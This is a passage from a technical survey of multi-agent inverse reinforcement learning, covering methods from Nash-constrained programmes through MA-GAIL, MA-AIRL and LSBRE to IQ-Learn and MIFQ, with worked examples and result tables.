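Lin and colleagues first tried the methods on two small grid games in which two players walk home. When the players followed a utilitarian Nash equilibrium, the utilitarian method recovered the rewards with zero error in both games. In the first game, Reddy and colleagues' method had an error of 0.104, and a method that treats the other player as part of the environment had an error of 0.271. But the utilitarian method imposes the same Nash constraints as Reddy and colleagues' method, and many rewards always satisfy those constraints because of potential shaping. The exact recovery must therefore come from the objective and from prior knowledge, and Lin and colleagues say they used strong prior information and tuned the penalties. The result was also fragile. Replacing the players' policies with random play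 in one of the 72 states raised the error to 0.052, and doing so in ten states raised it to 0.116.

The soccer test is more informative. Two players followed minimax policies in a zero-sum game, but the analyst did not know that the game was zero-sum and assumed an adversarial equilibrium. This assumption is correct, since a minimax equilibrium is also an adversarial one. A player using the resulting rewards then played opponents who had either the true rewards or rewards learned in other ways, for 5,000 rounds in each setting. The table gives the percentage of rounds it won and lost when the chance of losing the ball in a collision was 40%. The remaining rounds were ties.

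| Opponent's rewards | Vague prior, no links | Vague prior, links | Good prior, links |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 0 / 32.4 | 20.4 / 25.5 | 25.3 / 24.8 |
| Learned as zero-sum | 0 / 2.4 | 22.8 / 28.9 | 25.3 / 25.1 |
| Learned under plain Nash | 0 / 0 | 27.1 / 0 | 24.9 / 0 |
| Learned with the other player as environment | 0 / 0 | 25.1 / 0 | 25.8 / 0 |

With a good prior, the adversarial rewards were about as useful as the true ones. The opponent with plain Nash rewards won no rounds in any of the 18 combinations of prior and collision rule. Its assumption was correct but did not include the fact that the players were adversaries. It is hard to tell how much this omission affected the result, because the plain Nash programme also does not use the Gaussian prior, and the players in this game often have reason to randomise. The method that treats the other player as part of the environment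 provides better evidence that modelling the other player matters, because it does use a Gaussian prior and its rewards still won rounds under only one of the six priors.

All of Lin and colleagues' programmes assume exact equilibrium play. *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bergerson, 2021), a review of how such methods handle human error, concludes that Nash equilibrium suits human behaviour poorly because it assumes players are always rational and doesn't explain how they settle on one of several equilibria. The review reports more success with generalisations such as correlated and logit equilibria.

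### Imitating players with discriminators

The programmes for multi-step games also need a table of states and each player's complete policy, so they can't be used in most realistic environments. Song and colleagues proposed multi-agent generative adversarial imitation learning (MA-GAIL), which extends an earlier method for one demonstrator and needs only recorded play and a simulator.

Each player i has a learner with policy π_i and a discriminator D_i, a classifier that estimates the probability that an action came from the learner and not from the demonstrator. The objective is

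min over π, max over D of Σ_i ( E_π[log D_i(s,a_i)] + E_demo[log(1 − D_i(s,a_i))] )

where the first expectation is over the learners' play and the second over the recordings. Training repeats three steps:

1. Let the learners play together in the simulator.
2. Train each discriminator to tell its learner's actions from the demonstrator's.
3. Improve each policy by reinforcement learning, with −log D_i(s,a_i) as the reward, so that a learner earns more for actions that look like the demonstrator's.

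Song and colleagues derive this from a Nash equilibrium, assuming that the inferred rewards have only one equilibrium. The analyst can also build in a belief about how the players' rewards are related. If the players are fully cooperative, all learners get the same reward from one discriminator, which sets every agent-specific reward to zero. If their rewards may be unrelated, each learner has its own discriminator. If there are two opponents, their rewards are r and −r, and training uses the fact that a demonstrator should do at least as well against a learner as against the other demonstrator.

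In a cooperative game where one player tells another which landmark to go to, the version with a common reward matched the experts after 200 demonstrations. Behaviour cloning, which copies recorded actions by supervised learning, still performed far worse with 400. Song and colleagues also used a game where one player tries to reach a target and the other tries to keep it away, with learners in the first role facing a cloned opponent. Learners trained with separate discriminators scored 28.7. The zero-sum version, which makes the most specific assumption about the rewards, scored 27.8, and the common-reward version, whose assumption is wrong for this game, scored 26.6.

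These scores measure how well the learners play. The discriminators do not contain the demonstrators' rewards, as a single choice shows. Suppose Carla now crosses first on 80% of mornings. For a fixed learner, the best discriminator gives each action the learner's probability divided by the sum of the learner's and Carla's. This produces the following rewards:

| Learner crosses | Reward for crossing | Reward for waiting |
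|---|---|---|
| 40% of the time | 1.10 | 0.29 |
| 80% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 95% | 0.61 | 1.61 |

The reward depends on how the learner differs from Carla, and it reverses direction if the learner overshoots. Once the two match, the best discriminator outputs ½ everywhere, so a perfectly trained MA-GAIL gives every action the same reward. Such a constant reward is consistent with any behaviour.

MA-GAIL is enough for someone who only wants the policies. *MAAIP* (2023), for example, adapted it to make animated characters imitate recorded fights. Predicting what the players would do under different rules requires a reward that remains usable after training. A 2019 successor, which used MA-GAIL as its baseline, built such a reward into the discriminator.

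## 2019: Multi-agent adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

*Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and Ermon, 2019) keeps the adversarial training of Song and colleagues but defines each discriminator by a formula that contains a reward function. The method, MA-AIRL, fits one reward per player and needs only recorded play and a simulator. The formula comes from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), a method for a single demonstrator from *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017).

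### A discriminator with a reward inside it

Write π for the demonstrator's policy and q for the learner's. The AIRL discriminator is

D(s,a) = exp(f(s,a)) / ( exp(f(s,a)) + q(a|s) )

and estimates the probability that an action came from the demonstrator. (The MA-GAIL discriminator above estimated the probability that it came from the learner.) The algorithm already knows q, so it only has to learn f. It alternates between adjusting f, so that D separates the two sources better, and improving the learner with the reward

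log D − log(1 − D) = f(s,a) − log q(a|s).

The average of −log q is the policy's entropy, so the learner maximises f plus a bonus for randomness, as in the maximum causal entropy model with τ = 1.

Take Carla again, crossing first on 80% of mornings. The best discriminator gives each action Carla's probability divided by the sum of hers and the learner's. Setting this equal to the formula gives f = log π, which is −0.22 for crossing and −1.61 for waiting. These numbers are the same whether the learner crosses on 40%, 80% or 95% of mornings, whereas MA-GAIL's rewards changed with the learner and became uninformative once it matched Carla. (With many states, f also contains a term for how often each party visits a state, which disappears once their behaviour matches.)

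Unfortunately, log π is not a very useful reward. It is the solution with v = 0 in the general formula for rewards that fit, so for the two-button machine it is the top row of the table, where the demonstrator likes certain button presses for their own sake. Fu and colleagues call such a reward entangled, because it scores each action by how good it was in the original environment. To separate the two, they write

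f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

where g is the reward to keep and h absorbs the shaping. On the two-button machine, this leaves one solution up to a constant: g is 0 in A and 1.54 in B, and h takes the values 16.09 and 17.63. That is the middle row, which still makes sense after someone swaps the buttons.

Fu and colleagues prove that g recovers the true reward up to a constant if training finds the best f, the true reward depends only on the state, and the environment is deterministic. Every pair of states must also be joined by a chain of links, where two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step. They also prove that a reward that stays correct under every change of dynamics can depend only on the state.

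Their experiments show how much the restriction on g matters. In random decision processes with 16 states and 4 actions, a g that depended only on the state recovered the true reward. When g could also depend on the action, the learned reward was shaped, and a policy trained on it under new transition probabilities did only marginally better than random choice. They also trained a simulated four-legged robot to run, then shrank and disabled two of its legs. A new policy trained on the state-only reward scored 130, compared with 316 for one trained on the true reward and −59 for the policy that single-agent adversarial imitation had learned before the change. On tasks where nothing changed, AIRL and adversarial imitation did about equally well.

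A reward learned this way tends to explain behaviour only near the learner's current policy, which makes it hard to train a new policy on it from scratch. Fu and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping samples from the previous 20 rounds of training as additional examples of the learner's behaviour.

### Players who revise in turn

Extending AIRL to games requires knowing how probable the recorded play is under any given set of rewards. A Nash equilibrium rules out mistakes, while a logit equilibrium allows them but defines the policies only indirectly, through equations that must all hold at once. Yu and colleagues instead define the **logistic stochastic best response equilibrium** (LSBRE), a distribution that results from a process.

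Start with a single-round game, and imagine that the players adjust a tentative plan before they act. Player i looks at what the others currently plan to do and redraws its own action with probability proportional to

exp( λ r_i(a_i, a_−i) )

where λ is 1/τ and a_−i stands for the others' actions. The next player then does the same, and they keep taking turns. After many rounds, the probability of each joint action no longer depends on where the players started. This stationary distribution is the LSBRE. Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues (2010), in *Mixing Time and Stationary Expected Social Welfare of Logit Dynamics*, had already proposed a close relative as a solution concept, in which a randomly chosen player revises at each step. It always exists and is unique, while a game can have several Nash equilibria.

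Suppose that going first over the bridge is worth 3 to Carla and 2 to Dan, and that waiting is worth 0. If both drive onto the bridge, somebody has to reverse, which costs each of them 4. The shared reward r_0 is then −4 when both go and 0 otherwise, and the agent-specific rewards are 3 and 2 for going. The total rewards, with Carla's first, are:

| | Dan waits | Dan goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Carla waits** | 0, 0 | 0, 2 |
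| **Carla goes** | 3, 0 | −1, −2 |

With λ = 1, Carla chooses to go with probability e³/(1 + e³), or 95%, if Dan currently plans to wait, and with probability 27% if he plans to go. Dan's corresponding probabilities are 88% and 12%.

The stationary distribution has a simple form here, because one function describes both drivers' incentives. Let Φ be the shared reward plus both agent-specific rewards. Whenever one driver changes plan, that driver's reward changes by exactly as much as Φ does. Game theorists call this a potential game (the term has nothing to do with potential shaping), and Auletta and colleagues give its stationary distribution, in which each outcome has a probability proportional to exp(λΦ). Φ is 3 if only Carla goes, 2 if only Dan goes, 1 if both go and 0 if both wait. The table compares the result with two alternatives:

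| Outcome | Revising in turn (LSBRE) | Logit equilibrium | Revising simultaneously |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only Carla goes | 64% | 77% | 49% |
| Only Dan goes | 24% | 1% | 9% |
| Both go | 9% | 15% | 24% |
| Both wait | 3% | 7% | 18% |

In the logit equilibrium, each driver randomises independently and responds to the other's average behaviour. In the LSBRE, each responds to the other's actual plan, so their actions are correlated and they meet on the bridge less often. If both redraw their plans simultaneously, they meet much more often, even though Carla still goes on 73% of mornings and Dan on about a third. *Logit Dynamics with Concurrent Updates for Local-Interaction Games* (2012) reports the same pattern for two other small games, where simultaneous revision changes the stationary distribution a lot but not the expected number of players who choose each action.

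An LSBRE allows the demonstrators' actions in a given state to be correlated. It therefore assumes that they have some way to coordinate, such as eye contact between the drivers, which a recording may not show.

For a game with several steps, Yu and colleagues work backwards from the last one, where Q_i is simply player i's reward. At each earlier step t,

Q_i,t(s,a) = r_i(s,a) + E[ H_i,t+1 + Q_i,t+1(s′,a′) ]

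where H_i,t+1 is the entropy of player i's next choice. The players then revise in turn as before, with Q_i in place of r_i. Yu and colleagues prove that each player's policy, conditional on what the others do, is the solution to a maximum-entropy problem of the single-agent kind. This is what lets them reuse AIRL.

### When the players' rules conflict

In the bridge game, the stationary distribution agrees with the drivers' revision rules. Carla's rule is to go with probability 95% if Dan waits, and she does go on 95% of the mornings when he waits. Statisticians call such rules compatible. Yu and colleagues point out that the rules are compatible if all players have the same reward. As the bridge game shows, in a single round they remain compatible if each player also has an individual reward for their own action.

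In other games they are not. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The matcher wins 1 if the coins agree and loses 1 if they differ, and the other player's rewards are the reverse. With λ = 1, the matcher's rule is to match 88% of the time. Auletta and colleagues show that when the players revise in random order, all four outcomes are equally likely, so the coins agree only half the time. If the players take fixed turns, as Yu and colleagues assume, and the other player revises last in each round, the coins agree only 12% of the time. An analyst who inferred the matcher's reward from the fixed-turn frequencies would get the sign wrong and conclude that both players want the coins to differ.

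Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the rules can be incompatible. They cite statistical work in which the stationary distribution nearly agrees with the rules if an algorithm learned them from a large data set. Those learned rules all approximate one existing joint distribution, whereas the players' rules come from their rewards, and collecting more recordings does not make opposed rewards compatible.

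### Replacing the joint probability with a product

Maximum likelihood would choose the rewards that make the recorded joint actions most probable. Those probabilities come from the stationary distribution, which has no general formula. Even in a potential game, normalising it requires summing over all joint actions in each state, and ten players with five actions each have 9,765,625 joint actions.

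Yu and colleagues therefore use a pseudolikelihood, an idea the statistician Julian Besag published in 1975. It replaces the joint probability of the players' actions with a product of conditional ones:

π(a|s) ≈ ∏ π_i(a_i | a_−i, s)

The revision rule gives each factor directly, and normalising it requires summing over only one player's actions. The product of the factors is not a real probability. In the bridge example, it assigns 0.84 instead of 0.64 to the outcome where only Carla goes, and its values for the four outcomes add up to 1.52 instead of 1.

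It can still lead to the right rewards. When Dan waits, Carla goes 95% of the time, so the log odds of her going are 3, which is what she gains by going. When Dan goes, she goes 27% of the time, which gives −1. The same calculation for Dan gives 2 and −2. Each driver gains 4 less from going when the other is on the bridge, and this is the shared cost of meeting there. The conditional probabilities do not show how Carla feels about Dan going while she waits, because her choices would be the same if she enjoyed watching him cross.

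Yu and colleagues prove that the pseudolikelihood can replace the likelihood when there is enough data. They assume that the recordings are independent samples from an LSBRE and that each conditional probability is a differentiable function of the player's reward parameters. Then, with probability approaching 1 as the number of recordings grows, the pseudolikelihood's gradient is zero at a point that approaches the maximiser of the true likelihood. They also assume throughout that the LSBRE is unique and set λ to 1 for every player.

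The theorem does not guarantee that training will find this solution or that the solution corresponds to the true rewards. Its derivation also assumes that the revision rules are the conditional probabilities of the stationary distribution, which is correct only if the rules are compatible. In matching pennies with fixed turns, the joint frequencies do not depend on how much the matcher wants to match, so the true likelihood provides no information about his reward. The pseudolikelihood gives a definite but wrong answer.

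### The training loop

Over long trajectories, even the conditional probabilities are hard to normalise, so Yu and colleagues estimate them by sampling, with one AIRL discriminator per player:

D_i = exp(f_i) / ( exp(f_i) + q_i(a_i|s) )

The discriminators maximise

Σ_i ( E_demo[log D_i] + E_q[log(1 − D_i)] )

and the learners maximise Σ_i E_q[ f_i − log q_i(a_i|s) ]. As in AIRL, f_i has two parts:

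f_i = g_i(s,a_i) + γh_i(s′) − h_i(s).

After pretraining the learners by behaviour cloning, the algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Let the learners play together in the simulator, and draw samples from their play and from the demonstrations.
2. Adjust each player's g_i and h_i so that D_i separates the demonstrator's actions from the learner's more reliably.
3. Improve each learner's policy by reinforcement learning, using either g_i or log D_i − log(1 − D_i) as its reward.

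At the end it returns the policies q_i and the rewards g_i.

The discriminator's inputs affect what the rewards mean. Yu and colleagues write the objectives with f_i as a function of everyone's actions, but in their algorithm the discriminator for player i receives only that player's own action, along with the current and next states. *Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the method's reward in the same way.

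In MA-AIRL, g_i depends on the action. Fu and colleagues' recovery theorem requires a g that depends only on the state, so it does not apply here. In a deterministic environment with one demonstrator, for example, for any h there is an action-dependent g that produces the same f. The top and bottom rows of the two-button table would then be just as acceptable as the middle one.

### Shaping in games

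Removing shaping from players' rewards in a game would be good, because shaping can do harm there even if the environment stays the same. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, extended the single-agent proof to Nash equilibria, where it holds even if each player has a different shaping function. According to Yu and colleagues, this result also extends to LSBRE.

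Devlin and Kudenko also showed that shaping can change which equilibrium the players reach. In their game, one agent first chooses between a safe option, worth 9, and a risky one. After the risky choice, both agents receive 10 if they pick the same action and lose 10 if they don't. Without shaping, the agents reached the best outcome 72% of the time. A shaping function that encouraged coordination raised this to 100%. One that encouraged miscoordination lowered it to 0%, and the agents learned to take the safe option, which is also an equilibrium.

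New agents trained on an inferred reward may therefore behave differently from the demonstrators, even if the inferred reward differs from the true one only by shaping.

### Results in three particle worlds

Yu and colleagues tested MA-AIRL in three simulated worlds with moving particles. In cooperative navigation, three agents try to reach three landmarks. The other two, cooperative communication and keep-away, resemble tasks Song and colleagues used. In keep-away, the adversary has to infer which landmark is the target. Yu and colleagues trained demonstrators on the true rewards and recorded 200 episodes of 50 steps. They did not tell the algorithm whether the agents were cooperating or competing.

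These are the average returns in the two cooperative worlds, with the spread across random seeds:

| Policies | Navigation | Communication |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrators | −43.2 ± 2.7 | −12.71 ± 1.61 |
| MA-AIRL | −47.5 ± 2.5 | −12.73 ± 1.56 |
| MA-GAIL | −52.8 ± 3.0 | −12.81 ± 1.60 |
| Random | −391.3 ± 10.1 | −125.83 ± 3.49 |

MA-AIRL came closer to the demonstrators in navigation, but both methods closed at least 97% of the gap between random play and the demonstrators. The difference in communication was negligible.

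In keep-away, Yu and colleagues paired learned agents with demonstrators. Against the demonstrated adversary, MA-AIRL's target-seeker scored −6.79, MA-GAIL's scored −6.98, and the demonstrated one scored −6.80. These differences are smaller than the spread of about 0.3 across seeds. The adversaries differed more. The demonstrated target-seeker scored −7.37 against MA-AIRL's adversary, −6.92 against MA-GAIL's, and −6.80 against the demonstrated one, so MA-AIRL's adversary was the best blocker of the three.

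To evaluate the rewards, Yu and colleagues compared them with the true ones, using g_i for MA-AIRL and the logarithm of the discriminator's output for MA-GAIL. The linear correlation measures how close the relationship is to a straight line, and the rank correlation measures only whether the two rewards put things in the same order:

| Task | Linear, MA-GAIL | Linear, MA-AIRL | Rank, MA-GAIL | Rank, MA-AIRL |
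|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 0.556 | 0.882 | 0.792 | 0.934 |
| Communication | 0.612 | 0.848 | 0.879 | 0.936 |
| Keep-away, target-seeker | 0.497 | 0.720 | 0.424 | 0.534 |
| Keep-away, adversary | 0.392 | 0.667 | 0.653 | 0.907 |

MA-AIRL did better than MA-GAIL in every comparison. In navigation, MA-GAIL's correlation with the true reward started high but fell sharply during training, while MA-AIRL's stayed high. This decline is expected of MA-GAIL's discriminators, so MA-GAIL is a weak baseline for reward recovery.

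The correlations are good evidence that the inferred rewards contain information about the true ones, but not that the inferred rewards are free of shaping. Yu and colleagues describe comparing true returns and inferred rewards trajectory by trajectory. Since shaping mostly cancels over a trajectory, a heavily shaped reward could still correlate well with the true one. A stronger test would be to train new policies on the inferred rewards after changing the game, as Fu and colleagues did with their disabled robot, but the experiments do not include this.

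The tests also involved only two or three agents. Jeon, Barde and colleagues (2020) described MA-AIRL as sample-inefficient and proposed a more scalable successor in *Scalable Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Actor-Attention-Critic*.

### How the other players' actions drop out

Suppose that training succeeds completely and the learners' play exactly matches the demonstrators'. As in MA-GAIL, D_i is then ½ everywhere. Putting this into the formula gives

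exp(f_i) = q_i(a_i|s), and therefore f_i = log q_i(a_i|s).

The right-hand side does not contain the other players' actions, even if f_i is allowed to depend on them. But the pseudolikelihood uses the conditional probability π_i(a_i|a_−i,s), so the theory and the algorithm's ideal end point imply different f_i.

On the bridge, the disagreement is large. Let the recordings come from the LSBRE, so that Carla goes on 73% of mornings and Dan on 32%. Discriminators that receive only the driver's own action lead to the following values once each learner goes as often as its demonstrator:

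| Gain from going instead of waiting | Carla | Dan |
|---|---|---|
| True reward, other driver waits | 3 | 2 |
| True reward, other driver goes | −1 | −2 |
| Inferred from the driver's own actions | 1.0 | −0.7 |

The inferred reward gives Dan a preference for waiting, although he would gladly go first if Carla let him. The shared penalty for meeting on the bridge now shows up only as a lower apparent liking for crossing in each driver. An analyst would see a moderately hurried driver and a patient one, with no sign that both want to avoid meeting on the bridge.

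Giving the discriminators both actions would help in this example, because independent learners cannot exactly match drivers whose actions are correlated. The best f_i then keeps the true gains of 3 and −1 for Carla and 2 and −2 for Dan. But the learners play the logit equilibrium from the earlier table instead of imitating the drivers. If the demonstrators choose independently in each state, the learners can match them exactly, and the dependence on the other player's action disappears again.

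The shaping term h_i has a related problem. The next state usually depends on what everyone does, so the same action by player i may lead to several different states. For D_i to equal ½ in every case, h_i must have the same value in all of those states. If these equalities link all the states, h_i is constant everywhere, and g_i equals log q_i(a_i|s) plus a constant. The reward that MA-AIRL returns would then contain no information beyond the policy.

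Training in practice does not reach this limit, and the correlations in the particle worlds suggest that g_i still contained much more than the policy. Losing the other players' actions matters less if their effects soon show up in the state. For example, if they change the distance between two particles, a reward can penalise closeness without depending on anyone's action. The loss matters more when the conflict lies in the simultaneous choice itself, as on the bridge.

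### One reward per player

MA-AIRL has no term for a shared reward. It estimates N total rewards, and an analyst has to look for common elements afterwards. Yu and colleagues report that, in the cooperative worlds, the rewards learned separately for each agent were highly correlated with one another. These rewards' correlations with the true reward already imply some agreement. If two inferred rewards each have a linear correlation of 0.88 with the true one on the same data, they must have a correlation of at least 0.56 with each other.

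This shows that separately learned rewards can reveal cooperation when the agents' true rewards are identical. But every agent-specific reward b_i is zero in those worlds, and in keep-away the two agents have opposing aims. None of the experiments combined a shared reward with individual ones, so they do not show whether MA-AIRL could separate the two.

Comparing the inferred rewards after training would not reliably separate shared rewards from individual ones. Any shaping that a player's h_i fails to absorb stays in that player's g_i and can create false differences, like those between the two people at the two-button machine. Setting λ to 1 for everyone also makes a careless player appear to have weaker preferences than a careful one with the same reward. The more recent *MA-UITD* (2026) infers players' rewards from recordings alone, but it looks for a representative set of rewards that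 fits the data and does not claim to recover the true ones.

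## 2020 to 2026: One reward for many agents, and training without a discriminator

MA-AIRL trains a policy, a discriminator and a reward for every player, so learning from a recording of a hundred cars would require a hundred of each. Training is also unstable, because each discriminator has to adapt to a policy that is changing in response to it. Later researchers made the agents share part of the model to reduce computation, and some removed the discriminator to make training more stable.

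### One reward with a dial for each agent

*Multi-agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Latent Variables* (Gruver, Song and colleagues, 2020) fits a single reward function r(s,a|z) to all agents. Each agent i has its own value z_i of an unobserved, or latent, variable z. For drivers, z might range from relaxed to hurried. Every car's data helps train the same network, and the number of cars can vary between recordings.

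Since z is hidden, the probability of a trajectory τ is an average over all the values z could have, which is hard to compute. Gruver and colleagues therefore train an encoder, a network q(z|τ) that reads one agent's trajectory and outputs a distribution over plausible values of z. They then maximise a lower bound on the log-probability:

log p(τ) ≥ E_q[ log p(τ|z) ] − KL( q(z|τ) ‖ p(z) )

Here p(z) is a normal prior, and the KL term measures how far the encoder's answer is from it. The first term favours values of z that explain the trajectory, while the second discourages the encoder from giving every driver an unusual value. Given z, the first term is an ordinary AIRL problem, so training repeats these steps:

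1. The encoder reads a demonstrated trajectory and proposes a z.
2. A learner with policy π(a|s,z) acts in the simulator, using either this z or one drawn from the prior.
3. An AIRL discriminator, with r(s,a|z) in place of f, learns to tell the learner's actions from the demonstrated ones.
4. The learner improves its policy. It also pays a penalty if it cannot reproduce the trajectory that its z came from.

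We can write any such reward as the sum of r_0 = r(s,a|0) and b_i = r(s,a|z_i) − r_0. With a prior centred on zero, r_0 is the reward of a typical driver, so it includes an average amount of hurry, as the population mean does in the hierarchical models.

The latent variable z can express only the kinds of difference that the network has learned to associate with it, whereas a freely chosen b_i can express any preference, including one that only a single driver has. The advantage of z is that the encoder can estimate it for a new driver from one trajectory, without retraining. But training doesn't push the encoder to separate preferences from circumstances. If a driver is about to leave the motorway, a z that means "heading for the exit" helps to reproduce her trajectory just as well as one that means "in a hurry". The discriminator also lacks AIRL's shaping term, so with perfect training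 the reward would be log π(a|s,z).

Gruver and colleagues tested the method on drone recordings of German motorways and on aircraft trajectories near airports, and compared it only with a version without z. Adding z reduced the average distance between generated and real positions from 5.03 to 4.93 metres on the motorways and from 670 to 596 metres for the aircraft. These distances measure how closely the method imitates the recorded behaviour. The true rewards of the drivers and pilots are unknown, so Gruver and colleagues could only check that a plot of the learned reward looked plausible.

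### Sharing the critic instead of the reward

Much of the computation in MA-AIRL goes into its critics, the networks that estimate each agent's Q-values. Each critic takes in every agent's observations and actions, so adding an agent enlarges all the existing critics and requires a new one. In the MA-DAAC method of Jeon and colleagues, the agents share an attention mechanism. It computes how relevant each of the other agents currently is to agent i, and gives agent i's critic a weighted average of their information. The number of parameters then grows only linearly with the number of agents. The method also reuses data from earlier rounds of training. Each agent still has its own discriminator and reward, so the method requires no assumption about common goals.

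Jeon and colleagues tested this with 8 to 16 agents, half of them rovers and half towers. Each tower observes its rover's destination but cannot move, so it has to guide the rover with messages. To evaluate the inferred rewards, they discarded the trained policies and used the rewards to train new ones. With 16 agents and 50 demonstrations, the new policies scored 56.3 on a scale relative to MA-GAIL, compared with 32.9 for policies trained on MA-AIRL's rewards. Retraining tests a reward more directly than correlation does, but the environment stayed the same, so the result doesn't show whether the rewards would work in a different one.

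They could not reproduce the high correlations with the true rewards that Yu and colleagues had reported for MA-AIRL, perhaps because of differences in implementation. They also found that rewards with a low correlation could still produce expert behaviour, so a low correlation is weak evidence that a reward is useless for training.

Their experiments also showed a conflict between scale and robustness. Fu and colleagues' recovery theorem requires a reward that depends only on the state. In cooperative communication, the speaker sees the same target throughout an episode, so a reward based only on the speaker's own observations cannot distinguish a helpful message from a useless one. Giving each discriminator every agent's observations solves this, but it made learning much slower when there were many agents.

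### One reward for the whole team

In *Dec-AIRL*, Sengadu Suresh, Gui and Doshi (2023) assume that a team pursues a single reward, which makes every b_i zero. Each agent's policy uses only its own local state, although the discriminator and critic use the global state during training.

In a simulation where a robot feeds a patient, the demonstrators were trained agents. Afterwards, Sengadu Suresh and colleagues slightly shifted the patient's reported position to imitate sensor error. They compared their method with MA-AIRL and Co-GAIL, an imitation method for human-robot pairs. These are averages per episode, where a bad contact is any contact other than the spoon touching the mouth:

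| Policies | Steps to finish | Bad contacts | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrators | 24.5 | 4 | 148.6 |
| Dec-AIRL | 35 | 7 | 143.2 |
| MA-AIRL | 131.2 | 12 | 108 |
| Co-GAIL | 164.5 | 19 | 91.4 |

The other two robots relied on details of the patient's posture that a real robot cannot observe accurately. The improvement therefore probably comes from restricting the policies rather than from learning a better reward, though the experiment did not measure how good the learned reward was.

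They also recorded four pairs of people sorting onions on a conveyor belt, and trained a real robot to replace one person in a pair. By the reported averages, the human-robot teams binned three blemished onions and two good ones per session with both Dec-AIRL and MA-AIRL. Recall, the share of blemished onions that ended up in the bin, was higher with Dec-AIRL (75%) than with MA-AIRL (60%) because the Dec-AIRL sessions contained four blemished onions instead of five.

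A worker's behaviour can also change during a shift. Sengadu Suresh's dissertation, *Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration through Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), adds a type, such as "fatigued", to each agent's state. Each agent knows its own type and updates its beliefs about its teammate's type from the teammate's actions. The common reward depends on these types, so the robot can learn to speed up when its partner is tired, but not when the extra speed would endanger an alert partner. The published version is *Adaptive Human-Robot Collaboration using Type-Based IRL* (Sengadu Suresh, Doshi and Banerjee, 2025). According to the dissertation, the method earned higher rewards than Dec-AIRL in simulation and sorted more onions with a real robot, both of which are again measures of behaviour.

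With types, unlike with an added b_i, the tired worker and the alert one pursue the same reward under different conditions. If a worker pauses because he dislikes the job, a model whose only types are "alert" and "fatigued" can only represent the pause as fatigue.

### Rotating the whole scene

A team of robots on an open floor should behave the same way whichever direction is north. *Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses this symmetry to get more training data from each recording. It rotates or reflects all positions and directional actions together, which gives eight versions of every scene. It then trains the discriminators of MA-GAIL or MA-AIRL on all eight. This assumes that the environment and the demonstrators' policies have the same symmetry, but the agents do not have to be interchangeable or have the same reward.

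The researchers proved that the extra versions never increase an upper bound on the error in the estimated feasible rewards. In simulations, ten agents had to gather in one place, catch a fast prey or align their directions of movement. With 300 demonstrations of the alignment task, the symmetric version of MA-AIRL scored 286.2 and the ordinary one 247.5. On real robots, the symmetric version reduced the total distance travelled by 13% when gathering and 17% when chasing. They checked the rewards themselves by plotting them for one robot in one situation, where those from the symmetric version looked more sensible.

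The wrong symmetry can erase a preference. Anna takes the left lane on 95% of her trips. When the mirror image of each trip is added to her data, each outer lane accounts for about 48% of the trips.

### Inverse soft Q-learning

All of these methods still train discriminators. Inverse soft Q-learning (IQ-Learn), which Garg and colleagues introduced in 2021 for a single demonstrator, replaces the contest between reward and learner with a search over one function, Q. With the temperature set to 1, it works as follows:

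1. Start with any Q(s,a). It implies a soft value V(s) and the soft policy π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)).
2. It also implies a reward, r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′). The policy from the first step is already soft-optimal for this reward, so there is no need to train a learner separately.
3. Adjust Q to maximise E_demo[φ(r(s,a))] − (1 − γ) E[V(s_0)], where s_0 is the starting state and φ is a function that discourages large rewards.

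To see what the demonstrations contribute, leave φ out. With enough data, (1 − γ) E[V(s_0)] equals the average of V(s) − γV(s′) over the demonstrations, if later steps count for less in the usual way. The objective then reduces to

E_demo[ Q(s,a) − V(s) ] = E_demo[ log π(a|s) ],

which is the objective of behaviour cloning. Potential shaping does not change this objective, so all three reward functions in the table for the two-button machine fit equally well. The penalty φ breaks the tie, so the choice between them comes from the analyst. Removing the discriminator makes training easier but does not remove this ambiguity.

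### Factoring the Q-function of a team

For a team, V would require a sum over every joint action. In 2024, Bui, Mai and Nguyen, in *Inverse Factorized Soft Q-Learning for Cooperative Multi-agent Imitation Learning*, avoided this by giving each agent a local function Q_i, which depends only on its own observation and action. Their method, MIFQ, computes a soft value V_i from each Q_i and combines the agents' values with two mixing networks, M_Q and M_V:

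Q_tot = −M_Q(−Q_1, …, −Q_N), V_tot = M_V(V_1, …, V_N)

The networks' weights depend on the global state but are never negative, so raising one agent's value cannot lower the team's. Each agent can therefore use the soft policy from its own Q_i, and together these policies are optimal for the team objective. The networks are also convex, which together with the minus signs makes the objective concave in the Q-values. The objective therefore has a single best solution, and training does not have to keep up with a changing discriminator. In practice, though, neural networks compute the Q-values, and the objective need not be concave in those networks' parameters.

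Bui and colleagues tested MIFQ in StarCraft battles, a gold-mining game and three particle worlds. Here are some of the results, as win rates except in the last row, which gives returns:

| Task | Demonstrators | MIFQ | IQ-Learn, adding up the Q_i | MA-AIRL | MA-GAIL | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, Protoss, 5 v 5 | 86.7% | 72.7% | 39.8% | 42.6% | 42.6% | 19.5% |
| StarCraft, Terran, 10 v 10 | 81.7% | 72.7% | 35.9% | 2.3% | 1.0% | 6.2% |
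| Gold mining, hard | 69.8% | 39.8% | 11.7% | 17.2% | 20.9% | 12.5% |
| Particle world, covering landmarks | −11.1 | −24.2 | −21.6 | −26.5 | −24.3 | −20.5 |

The adversarial methods almost never won the larger Terran battle, while MIFQ came fairly close to the demonstrators. Adding up the agents' Q-values did much worse than MIFQ in the first three tasks, so the mixing networks matter as well as the lack of a discriminator. Behaviour cloning did best in two of the three particle worlds.

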